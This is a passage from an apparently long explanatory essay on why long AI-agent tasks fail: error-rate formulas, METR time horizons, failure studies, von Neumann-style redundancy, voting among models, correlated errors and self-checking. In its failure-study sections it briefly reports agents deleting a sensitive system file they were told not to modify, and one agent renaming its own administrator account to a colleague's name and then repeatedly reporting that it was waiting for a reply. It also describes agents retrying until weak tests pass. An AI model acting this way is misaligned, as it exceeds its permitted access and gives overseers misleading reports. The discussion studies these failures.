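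Video is much harder to fit in a context window, since Patel estimates that an hour of it uses about a million tokens. Separate context windows also don't combine what different copies of a model have learned. Patel argues that updating the weights could, so that lessons from one workplace would help in others. That would be a great commercial advantage, but no human worker can combine learning this way, so human-level general intelligence can hardly require it.

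### What can be written down

The disagreement is about which skills a model can learn by reading a record and which it has to practise. An agent could follow the billing team's missing tax rule as soon as it read the one sentence needed to state it. But a saxophone player has to practise, because reading instructions doesn't produce the necessary changes in breathing and fingers.

Patel's students are also complete beginners, whereas a model has already had a great deal of training when it reads its notes. An experienced clarinettist could make much better use of written advice about the saxophone. Even people often learn by combining reading with practice. In the comments on *Current Limitations of LLMs*, one reader says that good competitive Pokémon players reached that level only after many hours with strategy guides.

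Many skills at work are hard to describe but easy to demonstrate. At a dinner, a biologist told Patel that her work included deciding whether a dot on a slide was a macrophage, a kind of immune cell, or only looked like one. An AI researcher there said it would be easy to train a model to do this. Patel replies that every job involves many such judgements, which vary between laboratories and from day to day, and that building a training pipeline for each one isn't worthwhile.

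But the biologist might not need a pipeline. She could put 50 labelled slides in the model's context window and check whether it classifies the next one correctly. Patel's own essays suggest that this can work for some skills, since a few rewritten paragraphs were enough for the model to pick up a style he hadn't managed to describe. A harness could save those paragraphs and load them into the next session.

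An experimenter could measure how much practice adds by giving two copies of a model the same six months of work. Both would have access to the complete record of that work, but only one would have its weights updated. If the updated copy did the job no better, Patel would be wrong about that job. If its lead kept growing, the other copy would be missing something that the record couldn't supply.

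## Whether long tasks fail as fast as the formula predicts

LeCun's formula predicts how quickly success falls as a task gets longer, so experiments can check it. The prediction depends on the error rate staying the same throughout the task.

### Keeping a running sum

Sinha and colleagues, who derived the formula for task length, also tested whether the error rate stays constant. They gave models a prompt containing a dictionary that assigns numbers between −99 and 99 to five-letter English words. In each turn, the model receives one word, looks up its number and adds it to a running total. The prompt supplies the plan and all the facts the model needs, so any mistake is in carrying out the plan.

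Seven open models from the Qwen3 and Gemma3 families, with 4 billion to 32 billion weights, answered without writing out any reasoning. All but the two smallest were nearly perfect on the first turn, but the best of them, Qwen3-32B, had less than an even chance of getting through 15 turns without a mistake. A constant accuracy of about 95.5% per turn would produce that result, but Qwen3-32B started close to 100% and became less accurate as the task went on. Applying the formula to its first-turn accuracy would therefore have greatly overestimated its chance of completing 15 turns without a mistake.

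Larger models stayed accurate for many more turns than smaller ones, even when both were almost perfect on a single turn, so a short test would have missed most of the difference.

### Errors that cause more errors

Accuracy could fall because the context is getting longer or because it contains the model's own mistakes. To separate these causes, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's earlier answers with artificial ones and varied how many were wrong. Even when every earlier answer was correct, accuracy was lower at turn 100 than at the start, so length alone reduced it. Accuracy fell further as they added more wrong answers, an effect they call self-conditioning. This likely happens because models tend to continue a faulty text with more faults.

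Making the models bigger solved only the first problem. Three models with more than 200 billion weights were nearly perfect at turn 100 if the history was correct, but they still did worse as the history filled with errors. Telling a model to check its answers didn't fully solve the second problem either. Deleting old turns from the context helped, which is another case where a short record is more useful than a full one.

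Self-conditioning contradicts the assumption that errors are independent, and it makes the sceptic's case stronger.

However, the effect disappeared in Qwen3 models that reasoned in writing before each answer. Their accuracy at turn 100 stayed the same even when every earlier answer was wrong. Sinha and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning may have trained these models to get the right result instead of continuing the pattern. They also suggest that the models approached each turn afresh because the software removed their earlier reasoning from the context.

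Reasoning also let models do much more in one turn. In another test, the experimenters gave the model many words at once and searched for the most words it could add up correctly at least 80% of the time. Models that answered directly could add up no more than six. The last column of this table shows the error rate the formula implies for some of the models that reasoned first.

| Model | Steps in one turn at 80% success | Implied error rate |
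|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2,176 | 1 in 9,800 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 432 | 1 in 1,900 |
| Grok 4 | 384 | 1 in 1,700 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 120 | 1 in 540 |

All these models date from 2025, and Sinha and colleagues describe their findings as observations about current models, not permanent properties. They also found self-conditioning in more realistic tests, including online shopping and a simulated household. But an agent could do the running sum perfectly with a few lines of Python, and real work often lets an agent go back and fix a wrong total. The experiment shows that the error rate can change during a task, but it doesn't measure how quickly agents with tools fail at real projects.

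### METR's time horizons

METR, a research nonprofit, measures tasks by how long they take a skilled person. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. METR pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity to attempt each task, and takes the geometric mean of their successful times. An AI agent then attempts each task six times. METR fits a curve that relates the agent's chance of success to the human time, and the agent's 50% time horizon is the human time at which that chance is 50%.

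A two-hour horizon refers to tasks that would take a person about two hours. Agents are typically several times faster on the tasks they complete. METR would treat a thousand one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, not as a thousand-hour task. A typical long task is debugging a complex system, where each fix reveals a new problem that makes sense only to someone who knows what has already been tried.

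*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, METR's original paper, found that the 50% horizon of the leading models had doubled about every seven months since 2019. Growth has since sped up. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) puts the doubling time at about 3.6 months, which multiplies the horizon by about ten in a year, compared with a little over three at the earlier rate. The horizon was about an hour in March 2025, and by November 2026 public models had reached up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers.

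If agents fail at a constant rate, doubling the horizon means halving that rate. Going from one hour to 27 would cut the chance of failure in an hour's worth of work from 50% to about 2.5%. On this assumption, developers are now halving the error rate more than three times a year. Razied, who defended LeCun's argument, thought that halving it once would be an outstanding feat.

METR's original paper attributes the growth in time horizons mainly to greater reliability and a better ability to adapt to mistakes, along with better reasoning and tool use. An agent that breaks a program, reads the error message and repairs it still counts as a success. Time horizons therefore reflect recovery from errors, which LeCun's formula leaves out.

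### How reliable the trend is

The growth rate of METR's time horizons is more certain than the horizons themselves. ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed METR's data in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, allowing for uncertainty in the times humans took, which METR treats as exact. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. But people differ a lot in how quickly they work, and a systematic error as large as that difference would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, putting a 27-hour horizon anywhere between 12 and 62 hours. Counting failed human attempts, which METR leaves out, raised the horizons by 28% to 47%. ErnestScribbler could not test whether METR had given the harder tasks to stronger professionals, which could also affect the doubling time.

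Long tasks are the weakest part of the data. METR (2026) had measured human times for only 5 of the 31 long tasks in the suite it introduced in January, and used estimates for the rest. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Ajeya Cotra (2026), who works at METR, illustrates the resulting uncertainty with Claude Opus 4.6, which has an estimated horizon of about 12 hours and a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The horizons also depend on how METR fits the curve. In March, METR (2026) reported that fixing one mistake in the fitting lowered the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20%. By May, METR was warning that its tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours, and the November figures rely on new tasks.

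*(Updated) METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories* fits four models of progress to METR's data. The models fit about equally well and give similar results for the past, but their forecasts differ greatly.

METR's tasks are also tidier than most jobs because they are self-contained, have precise instructions, and can be scored by software. METR found that agents do worse on messier tasks and when people judge the work as a whole. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares forecasts with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. At 80% success, the estimated METR horizons for the same models were 33 times as long as the horizon at OpenAI and 41 times as long as the one at Google. Those estimates were extrapolated from a general index of AI capability, not measured by METR, so some of the gap may come from the extrapolation. The rest would mean that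 agents handle much shorter tasks in ordinary research than on a test. Naam also reports that the horizon at OpenAI grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than the forecasts predicted.

### Ord's constant rate of failure

In 2025 the philosopher Toby Ord proposed a simple model of METR's results, in which an agent has the same chance of failing in every minute of a task, counted in human time. This is LeCun's formula with minutes in place of tokens. Success then has a half-life, like a radioactive substance. If T is the 50% horizon, the chance of completing a task of length t is

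P(success) = 0.5^(t/T)

Setting this equal to 0.8 gives the 80% horizon:

t/T = ln 0.8 / ln 0.5 ≈ 0.32

Under the formula, an agent that completes half of all one-hour tasks should complete 80% of tasks that take about 19 minutes. For 99% success, tasks have to be 69 times shorter than the agent's 50% horizon, which is the task length at which it succeeds half the time. An agent with a 50% horizon of 27 hours should complete 99% of tasks that take about 23 minutes.

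If the failure rate instead rises during a task, the 80% and 50% horizons are closer together. For example, if the rate grows in proportion to the time elapsed, the ratio of the 80% horizon to the 50% horizon is 0.57. If the rate falls during a task, the ratio is below 0.32.

METR publishes both horizons, so anyone can compare them with Ord's prediction. *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) lists the figures for o3 and GPT-5, and the other two rows come from METR's later estimates.

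| Model | 50% horizon | 80% horizon | Ratio | 80% horizon at a constant rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 4 min | 37 s | 0.15 | 1 min 17 s |
| o3 | 1 h 32 min | 20 min | 0.22 | 30 min |
| GPT-5 | 2 h 17 min | 25 min | 0.18 | 44 min |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (first estimate) | 14 h 30 min | 1 h 3 min | 0.07 | 4 h 40 min |

Every ratio is below 0.32. Taken at face value, the figures mean that agents fail more often on short tasks, and less often on very long ones, than a constant failure rate predicts.

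But the ratio depends heavily on the type of curve METR fits. The curve has two parameters, one for its position and one for its slope:

ln(P / (1 − P)) = α − β log₂ t

At 50% success the left side is zero, and at 80% it is ln 4. Subtracting one equation from the other gives

(80% horizon) / (50% horizon) = 2^(−ln 4 / β)

so the ratio contains no information beyond the slope. METR (2026) warns that the two horizons are therefore not independent measurements. If a new model does better on very long tasks, the whole curve becomes flatter, and its 80% horizon can go down even if it has got no worse at short ones. That may have happened with Claude Opus 4.6.

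Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, compared this method with one that gives every AI the same slope. On 11 of 12 measures, the shared-slope method better predicted data left out of the fit. It also gives every AI the same ratio, so the apparent drop from 0.22 to 0.07 is weak evidence that newer agents fail differently.

### Tasks of the same length are not equally hard

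The bigger problem with using these ratios to test Ord's model is that METR fits its curve to results from many different tasks, not to records of when one agent fails during one long task.

Suppose half of all tasks suit an agent well and half don't. Its success rate has a half-life of ten hours on the first kind and 30 minutes on the second, and each kind follows Ord's model exactly. When success is averaged over both kinds, though, the 50% horizon is 97 minutes and the 80% horizon is about 20 minutes, a ratio of 0.21, which is close to the ratios for o3 and GPT-5. The average failure rate falls with task length because most of the successes on long tasks come from the kind that suits the agent, not because the agent becomes more careful.

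In METR's data, a model's success rate varies widely from task to task. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. If it had an even chance of success on each task, six attempts at a task would all succeed or all fail only about 3% of the time. Claude Opus 4.6 had a similar spread on the 19 tasks that METR estimated would take people more than eight hours. According to Cotra, it solved 14 of them at least some of the time, including four reliably.

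Whether an agent fails depends much more on the task than on a chance error at some step. An agent that lacks a skill the task needs will fail however few steps there are, and running it again won't help. LeCun's formula treats errors as independent from step to step, which fits the middle third of GPT-5's results better than the other two thirds.

Human time is also an imperfect measure of how hard a task is for an AI. Nguyen and Fithian estimated the difficulty of all 228 tasks in METR's suite from the results of 26 AIs. Difficulty barely rose between tasks that take humans two minutes and those that take 30 minutes, and then rose steadily. Under Ord's model, an agent with a 30-minute horizon should complete 95% of two-minute tasks but only 50% of 30-minute tasks. The nearly equal difficulty of these tasks is hard to reconcile with a constant rate of failure per minute. It also means that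 extending the horizon from three minutes to 30 was a much smaller achievement than extending it from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

Cotra doubts that very long tasks are long in the same sense as shorter ones. Several people can't usefully split the work of debugging one failing test, but most projects that take many months consist of pieces that take a few weeks each. If agents could divide such projects perfectly, a horizon of perhaps 80 hours would be enough for a project of any size. Cotra thinks this probably won't fully work, because people on a project benefit from an intuitive grasp of the whole that no list of tasks captures. Dividing a six-month project so cleanly that nobody needs that grasp might itself take two months.

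### How long runs go wrong

Vending-Bench, a test that Axel Backlund and Lukas Petersson published in 2025, shows how agents fail, which success rates alone do not. An agent runs a simulated vending machine business, ordering stock, setting prices and paying a daily fee, and a run can exceed 20 million tokens. Each decision is easy, but every model had some runs that derailed because it misread a delivery schedule, forgot an order or got stuck in a loop. The models rarely recovered.

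Backlund and Petersson found no clear link between these failures and the moment when the context window filled up, which counts against the idea that agents fail mainly because they run out of room. Long contexts may still contribute, since accuracy can fall well before the window is full. The pattern looks more like a switch from a good run to a bad one than a steady accumulation of small errors, and the repair rate after the switch appears close to zero.

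A sharp change also appears when experimenters deliberately lengthen tasks. In *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage*, Wang, Bai and colleagues (2026) added necessary steps to existing tasks or joined several tasks together. They tested GPT-5-mini and Claude 4 Sonnet on websites, operating systems, databases and simulated robots. Success usually held steady or declined gently at first, then dropped sharply. A constant error rate would instead make success fall most over the first few added steps. The drop came at different lengths in different fields, and almost immediately in robot tasks.

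These results suggest that the rate of failure rises during a task, whereas METR's ratios seem to show the opposite. Both can be true, because making one task longer can raise the chance of failure at each step, while a curve across hundreds of different tasks flattens out because some of them suit the agent. But the experiment measured length in subtasks. If later subtasks need more actions than earlier ones, the drop in success will look more sudden than it would if length were measured in actions.

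An LLM sorted the failures by cause, and planning mistakes were prominent among them. The researchers also emphasise forgetting, which includes ignoring an instruction that is still in the context window. For example, one agent was told not to modify sensitive system files and later deleted one. But forgetting, lack of memory and false assumptions together made up only 27.5% of the failures. The rest came from planning mistakes, misunderstood instructions, unexpected changes in the environment and the accumulation of earlier mistakes.

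### Where errors enter

In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) give the most detailed account of individual failures. They had copies of Claude read the complete records of 95 failed runs by teams of agents and find the earliest mistake that led to each failure. The median mistake came 18% of the way through the run. They also cite a study of 1,794 runs by coding agents, in which the first error typically came early and the symptoms appeared much later.

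In one run from a simulated software company, an agent had to ask a colleague called Alex Turner where to find some code. The agent was logged into the company chat as an administrator, and it renamed its own account "Alex Turner". It then sent the question to someone else and spent the remaining 81 turns reporting that it was waiting for a reply. A formula that gives each of those turns its own small chance of failure doesn't describe this run, because a few bad decisions had already ruined it before the waiting began.

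Early mistakes alone don't disprove a constant error rate. At a constant rate, the first fatal error in failed runs would come about halfway through on average if failures were rare, and earlier if they were common, because few runs would get far before something went wrong. But for runs of equal length, a constant rate puts the median at 18% of the way through only if about 98% of all runs fail. Failure can also make a run longer, as it did for the agent waiting for Alex Turner, so the original mistake falls earlier as a fraction of the run.

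The findings about recovery are more discouraging. In 72% of the failed runs, the record contained evidence against the mistake before the run failed, but in 88% of those cases no agent acted on it. An agent or tool detected a problem in 31% of all the runs, but no response ever removed the faulty information or plan. Going back to an earlier saved state would have been enough to recover in only 35 of the 95 runs. In most of the others, the fault was in a plan or policy that the agents would have followed again.

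All 95 runs ended in failure, however, so the sample excludes any run in which an agent caught its mistake and finished the job. The figures describe only unrepaired failures and can't show how often agents in general repair their mistakes. The judgements also came from an LLM. People had separately marked the decisive mistake in 88 of the runs, and in 37 of those the LLM placed the origin earlier than they did.

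Some failures had nothing to do with the agents' reasoning. In one group of 58 runs, a lead agent worked with several specialists. In 26 of them, the model provider's content filter stopped the lead agent, and the harness then produced a final answer that no agent had written. People who reviewed most of these runs blamed one of the other agents. Counting all 26 as compounding errors would attribute to the model a fault in the software around it.

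### The version that survives

A more general formula allows the chance of failure to change. Let h₁ be the chance that the run fails for good at the first step, h₂ the chance that it does so at the second step if it survived the first, and so on. Then

P(success) = (1 − h₁)(1 − h₂) … (1 − hₙ)

This is true of any task, because it follows from the definition of the h's. An error that the agent later repairs doesn't count towards the h's. LeCun's formula is the special case in which they are all equal, and the evidence is against that. In models that don't reason first, h rises as errors build up in the context. h also differs enormously between tasks of the same length, and the accuracy of a single step predicts it poorly.

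The general formula still supports part of the sceptic's argument, because the chance of success shrinks towards zero as tasks get longer if h stays above some fixed positive level. For any one model, longer tasks of the same kind are therefore riskier, and high reliability is possible only on tasks much shorter than the 50% horizon. But the level of h depends on the model and harness, and it has been falling quickly on METR's tasks.

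The shape of the curve matters most for tasks far beyond the horizon. Suppose the billing project would take a skilled person 160 hours, and an agent has a 50% horizon of 27 hours. If the agent fails at a constant rate, it has about a 1.6% chance of completing the project. If its success instead follows the type of curve METR uses, with the slope fitted to GPT-5, the chance is about 19%. Neither number is a reliable forecast, because both extend a curve to a task about six times as long as the horizon. The 27-hour figure also comes from tasks with checkable answers, whereas the billing team had no test for the old contracts.

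## Whether unreliable steps can make a reliable whole

Computer engineers faced compounding errors long before language models existed. A computer of the early 1950s might contain 2,500 vacuum tubes, each switching many thousands of times a second, and one misfire could spoil a calculation. In his 1952 lectures *Probabilistic Logics and the Synthesis of Reliable Organisms from Unreliable Components*, published in 1956, the mathematician John von Neumann showed how to build a reliable machine from such parts. The lectures' central idea is still the main technical answer to sceptics' argument about compounding errors.

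### Three machines and a vote

Von Neumann's basic method is to give the same input to three copies of a machine and pass their outputs to a component that returns the majority answer. Let η be the chance that each copy is wrong, and let ε be the chance that the majority component itself fails. If the copies fail independently, at least two of them are wrong with probability 3η² − 2η³. The final output is then wrong with probability

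η′ = ε + (1 − 2ε)(3η² − 2η³)

If the copies are wrong 5% of the time and the majority component fails 1% of the time, the output is wrong 1.7% of the time. With another vote at every stage, the error rate settles at just over 1%, however many stages there are. But if the majority component fails one time in six or more, the output eventually becomes no better than a coin toss, even with voting.

That threshold applies in the most favourable case. For a method that works on any network, von Neumann needed components that fail less than 0.73% of the time, and the number of components tripled with every extra step in the longest chain. He estimated that a chain of 160 steps would need more components than there are electrons in the universe. He therefore designed a method that needs fewer components. It carries each signal on a bundle of wires, regularly pushes the wires towards the majority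 value, and tolerates a failure rate of up to about 1.07%. With components that fail 0.5% of the time, a bundle of 1,000 wires gives a wrong or unclear signal in 2.7% of operations, and a bundle of 10,000 does so in about one in six billion operations.

Redundancy is also a partial answer to the argument about lost information. *Noise Quantification and Control in Circuits via Strong Data-Processing Inequalities* (Sun, 2025) explains a stricter version of the data processing inequality, under which a component with a 1% error rate passes on at most 96% of the information it receives about an input. Less than 2% can therefore survive a chain of 100 such components. But the limit applies to each path through the machine, and extra copies give the information more paths.

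All this depends on failures being independent. Von Neumann shuffled the wires in each bundle at random, because errors that stay together can reinforce one another instead of cancelling out. He also assumed that every component always fails at the same rate, which he called "an unrealistic assumption".

### A million moves without a mistake

*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) applied the same idea to language models. The task was the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of disks of different sizes from the first of three pegs to the third, one disk at a time, without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution for D disks takes 2^D − 1 moves, so 20 disks take 1,048,575. Leading models that wrote out the whole solution by themselves had rarely succeeded with more than five or six disks, which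 take 31 and 63 moves.

Their system gives each agent a single move to make:

1. The harness sends an agent the rules, a strategy, the previous move and the current position of every disk.
2. The agent replies with the next move and the position that results from it.
3. The harness discards the reply if it is longer than 750 tokens or in the wrong format.
4. The harness collects more replies until one answer has k more votes than any other.
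5. The winning position goes to a new agent, which makes the next move.

The strategy is to move the smallest disk one peg clockwise unless it was moved on the previous turn. If it was, the next step is to make the only legal move that leaves it in place.

The agents ran on GPT-4.1 mini, a small model that doesn't reason at length before answering, with k set to three. They made all 1,048,575 moves correctly.

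Discarding bad replies helped because long or malformed replies were often a sign of confusion. Roughly 10% of replies longer than about 700 tokens were wrong, compared with about 0.1% of shorter ones. In one long reply, the model misread the position and then repeated the same reasoning until it reached the token limit.

### Why a small lead is enough

Suppose a reply is right with probability p, and all wrong replies give the same answer, which is the worst case for a vote. If the right answer wins after n wrong votes, it has n + k votes. Any particular order of those votes has probability

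p^(n+k) (1 − p)^n

Now reverse every vote. The wrong answer wins instead, and the probability of that sequence is

p^n (1 − p)^(n+k)

Dividing one by the other gives (p/(1 − p))^k, whatever n is. Every sequence that the right answer wins has a mirror image that it loses, so the odds in its favour are (p/(1 − p))^k to 1. As a probability, this is

P(right answer wins) = 1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)^k)

If p is 0.99, a lead of k makes the odds 99^k to 1. With a lead of three, they are about 970,000 to 1, so a run of a million moves will still have about one wrong vote on average. With a lead of four, they are about 96 million to 1. The table shows the chance of a run without any mistakes.

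| Lead required | Average votes per step | 1,000 steps | 1,048,575 steps | 100 million steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no real vote) | 1.00 | 0.004% | about 0 | about 0 |
| 2 | 2.04 | 90% | about 0 | about 0 |
| 3 | 3.06 | 99.9% | 34% | about 0 |
| 4 | 4.08 | over 99.99% | 99% | 35% |
| 5 | 5.10 | over 99.99% | 99.99% | 99% |

Raising the required lead by one multiplies the number of steps the system can handle by about 99 but adds only about one vote per step. Going from a million steps to 100 million therefore increases the votes needed per step by only a quarter. The required lead grows with the logarithm of the number of steps, s, so the total number of votes grows as s ln s. With an error rate of one in 1,000, closer to what the experimenters measured, a lead of three gives a 99.9% chance of a perfect million-move run.

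LeCun's formula still applies, because every vote could go wrong and the risk accumulates with each one. But the error rate in the formula is now the rate for a whole vote, and developers can make it as small as they like by generating more replies for each vote.

The agents have to vote often. If they voted on 1,000 moves at a time, hardly any stretch would be free of errors, and at p = 0.99 the cost would be about 23,000 times as high by Meyerson and colleagues' formula. But their agents can be much less reliable than von Neumann's components. Ordinary software counts the votes and almost never makes a mistake, so p only has to be above one half.

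### What the puzzle supplied

The experiment tested whether agents could carry out a plan, and every prompt contained an unusually good one. The positions of the 20 disks were all the next agent needed, so handoffs lost no information. Each step had exactly one right answer, which software could compare character by character. The experimenters knew all the right answers in advance, so they could measure the error rate on a sample of moves and calculate how large a lead they needed.

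A short computer program could have solved the puzzle too. Meyerson and colleagues reply that they wanted to measure how far LLM steps can be chained together, and that the puzzle is a good test of this. They distinguish execution from insight, which includes finding a strategy, and leave open whether there are important problems that nobody can break into small enough steps.

They also tried a more general system in which agents propose ways to divide a problem, vote on the proposals and combine the results. It multiplied pairs of five-digit numbers perfectly and got 95% of six-digit problems right. This is a modest start, since schoolchildren learn a standard way to break multiplication into steps. The billing project has no standard way to divide the work, and someone would have to realise that old contracts needed their own rule before anyone could vote on the tax code line by line.

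### Mistakes that voters share

In two trial runs on the same 10,000 moves, GPT-4.1 mini got no move wrong both times. In the full run, however, move 10,241 took 18 votes, because in many replies the model read the list of disks on a peg from the wrong end and mistook the bottom disk for the top one. The right answer won partly because the wrong replies gave different resulting positions, which split their votes.

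If most replies to a step are wrong in the same way, more votes only make failure more certain.

*Selective Verification in Multi-Agent Orchestration with Large Language Models* (2026) models workers that occasionally all enter a shared failure state, in which each is wrong more often than usual. If each is then wrong more than half the time, adding workers can't bring the error rate below the frequency of that state. If the workers entered such a state on an average of one move in a million in the puzzle, the chance of a perfect run would be at most about 35%, however large the lead.

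Shared mistakes are much more common when models make judgements. In *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents*, Li and Hai (2026) collected 174,384 votes from 28 models, which checked facts, mathematical solutions, programs and answers to questions that invite popular misconceptions. They estimated how closely the voters' underlying leanings matched, on a scale where 0 means independent errors and 1 means identical ones. For repeated votes by the same model, the median was 1.00, and a majority of three was hardly better than a single vote. For open models from different families, the average was about 0.6.

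They also give a formula for the error that remains with an unlimited number of voters. If each voter is right with probability p and the correlation is ρ, the majority is wrong with probability

Φ(−Φ⁻¹(p) / √ρ)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. With voters who are right 80% of the time and a correlation of 0.6, an infinite committee is still wrong about 14% of the time, compared with 20% for one voter.

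The puzzle and the judgement tasks probably gave such different results because they produce different kinds of error. If a model usually makes the right move but occasionally slips, the next sample is unlikely to slip in the same place, so voting removes the error. But if the model has learned a popular misconception, it will repeat it in nearly every sample, and voting won't correct it.

Voting among models from different companies helps less than it would if their errors were independent. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) found in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* that when two models on one leaderboard both got a multiple-choice question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% expected by chance. More accurate models agreed on wrong answers more often, even when they came from different companies, so voting may not become more effective as models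 improve.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, estimates how many independent voters a panel is worth:

effective votes = n / (1 + (n − 1)φ)

Here n is the number of judges and φ is the average correlation between their errors. Nine judges from seven model families had a φ of 0.39, so they were worth only 2.2 independent votes, and no number of similar judges could be worth more than 2.6. The panel was right 72% of the time, about the same as its best member alone (71.8%). Independent judges of the same quality would have been right about 94% of the time. However, the task was to decide how one sentence bears on another, and an answer counted as right if most of 100 people had chosen it, so some of the shared errors may have been reasonable readings of an ambiguous sentence.

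Mathematics problems have clearer answers. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) tested 67 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, and found that all of them failed on 17 of 330 problems, or 5.2%, so no method that picks one of the models' answers could have scored above 94.8%. The correlations between pairs of models predicted that they would all fail on only about 2.3%, so measuring pairs can make a large panel look safer than it is. With only 17 such problems, the true rate at which all the models fail could be anywhere from 3% to 8%, and a mistake in the answer key would also look like a failure by every model.

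Voting still beats a single attempt on many tests. *PACE* (Sajjadi Mohammadabadi, 2026) reports averages from another team's study of 14 combinations of model and test. A single attempt scored 67.0%, a vote among five attempts scored 74.7%, and a debate among five agents scored 71.5%. The vote counted the debaters' opening answers, so the discussion that followed lowered the score, as can happen when debaters persuade one another of a wrong answer.

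### Checking instead of voting

A perfect checker asks much less of the agents than a vote does. The right answer has to be the most common one to win a vote, but a checker needs it to appear only once. Suppose an agent solves a problem on 5% of its attempts. If the wrong attempts agree with one another, the right answer will almost certainly lose a vote, but the chance that at least one of 100 independent attempts is right is

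1 − 0.95^100 ≈ 99.4%

As Miranda notes, a model working with a proof assistant such as Lean can also go back or try again after an invalid step. If every attempt fails, the checker at least shows the failure, whereas a panel can agree unanimously on a wrong answer.

Most checkers are imperfect, so an agent that keeps trying until it passes may deliver a wrong answer. Suppose an agent has a 5% chance of writing a correct program on each attempt, and it retries until one passes a test suite that accepts every correct program and 10% of the wrong ones. Each attempt has a 9.5% chance of producing a wrong program that passes, so the program it finally delivers is wrong about 66% of the time. With the same tests, an agent that is right on 99% of its attempts would deliver a wrong program only about 0.1% of the time. Weak tests are therefore much more useful for catching occasional errors than for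 getting correct work out of an agent that usually fails.

A second model can review work that has no tests, but it may share the first model's misconceptions. Kim and colleagues found that models used as judges overrated models less accurate than themselves, because they accepted wrong answers that they would also have given. They underrated more accurate models, because they couldn't recognise a right answer to a question they had got wrong.

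Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, calculate how often two reviewers both accept a false claim. If they do so individually at rates p₁ and p₂, and their errors have correlation ρ, the joint rate is

p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

Two reviewers who each accept 10% of false claims would both accept 1% of them if their errors were independent. With a correlation of 0.3, they would both accept 3.7%. In tests on 15 open models, pairing models from different families lowered the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. Another way of reading the models' internal activity showed no improvement. Choosing a more accurate reviewer would often help more than choosing a less similar one.

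A consistency check can catch some shared errors even when the right answer isn't available. A reviewer that accepts both "sixty-one is larger than seventy-two" and "sixty-one is smaller than seventy-two" must be wrong about one of them. But if the reviewer accepts the false claim and rejects the true one, its answers are consistent and the check can't expose the error.

### Asking a model to check itself

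The cheapest check is to ask a model to look at its own answer again, with no new information. This can repair wrong answers, but it can also spoil right ones. Zhang (2026), in *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?*, expresses the net effect as

change in accuracy = (1 − A) × recovery rate − A × harm rate

where A is the accuracy before revision, the recovery rate is the share of wrong answers that revision corrects, and the harm rate is the share of right answers that it spoils. On a reading test, Llama-3.1-70B corrected 35% of its wrong answers and spoiled only 5.4% of its right ones. Its accuracy still fell, because it had far more right answers to spoil: it corrected 122 and spoiled 159.

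Across 29 open models, revision lowered accuracy in 20 of 28 cases on that reading test, 10 of 28 on school mathematics and 9 of 26 on reasoning about causes. Some models improved a lot, such as Llama-3.1-8B, which had many wrong answers to correct in mathematics and rose from 17.4% to 43.0%.

The formula is discouraging for long tasks, which need high step accuracy to begin with. If an agent gets 99% of steps right and corrects 35% of its errors on a second look, the second look raises accuracy only if it introduces errors into fewer than about one in 280 correct steps.

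*From Hallucination to Structure Snowballing* (2026) cites research that found models have more trouble finding their errors than fixing them. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) cites a finding that stronger models correct a smaller share of their own errors than weaker ones, because the errors they still make are deeper. *The Self-Correction Illusion* (2026) notes that when self-correction works, the signal usually comes from outside the model, such as from a tool, but it also mentions models that learned to correct themselves through reinforcement learning. Zhang's results come from open models, several of them from 2024, so the newest models may have much better recovery and harm rates, though they would still face the same trade-off.

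### Perfect steps in the wrong plan

The strategy in the Hanoi experiment works only for an even number of disks. With 21 disks, agents that followed it perfectly would make only legal moves but finish with the whole stack on the second peg instead of the third. Requiring a larger lead in each vote would make the agents more likely to follow the strategy, and so more likely to reach the wrong peg.

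Von Neumann's method has the same limitation. It begins with a design for a machine made of perfect parts, then replaces each part with a reliable group of unreliable ones. If the design is for the wrong calculation, the finished machine will reliably perform that calculation. A proof assistant likewise accepts a valid proof even when the formal theorem isn't the one its author meant to state.

Agents can also vote on the plan, as Meyerson and colleagues propose, but voting works least well there. Two good plans rarely match word for word, so software can't simply count identical votes. The voters also tend to share whatever misunderstanding led to a bad plan. In the billing project, a thousand copies of the agent that deleted the older tax rule would all have read the same incomplete notes and would probably have voted to delete the rule too.

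Catching that error requires evidence from outside the plan. Checking the final totals can reveal a bad plan even if every step followed it correctly. But someone first has to decide what the totals should match, and no test based on that decision would catch a mistake in it.

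## How much is lost when models summarise and pass on work

If a thousand agents voted on the billing team's tax code, they would all rely on notes that leave out the older rule. The data processing inequality can't be used to predict how often notes are that bad, because it holds whether a handoff loses everything or nothing. Researchers have therefore started to measure the losses by checking which facts survive in a summary or message, and what the next agent does with them.

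### Reading a long history

An agent that keeps its whole history has lost nothing, but it may still overlook information it needs. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) cites research showing that models underuse information in the middle of the context window, and that their accuracy falls as the context grows, even when the relevant facts are present.

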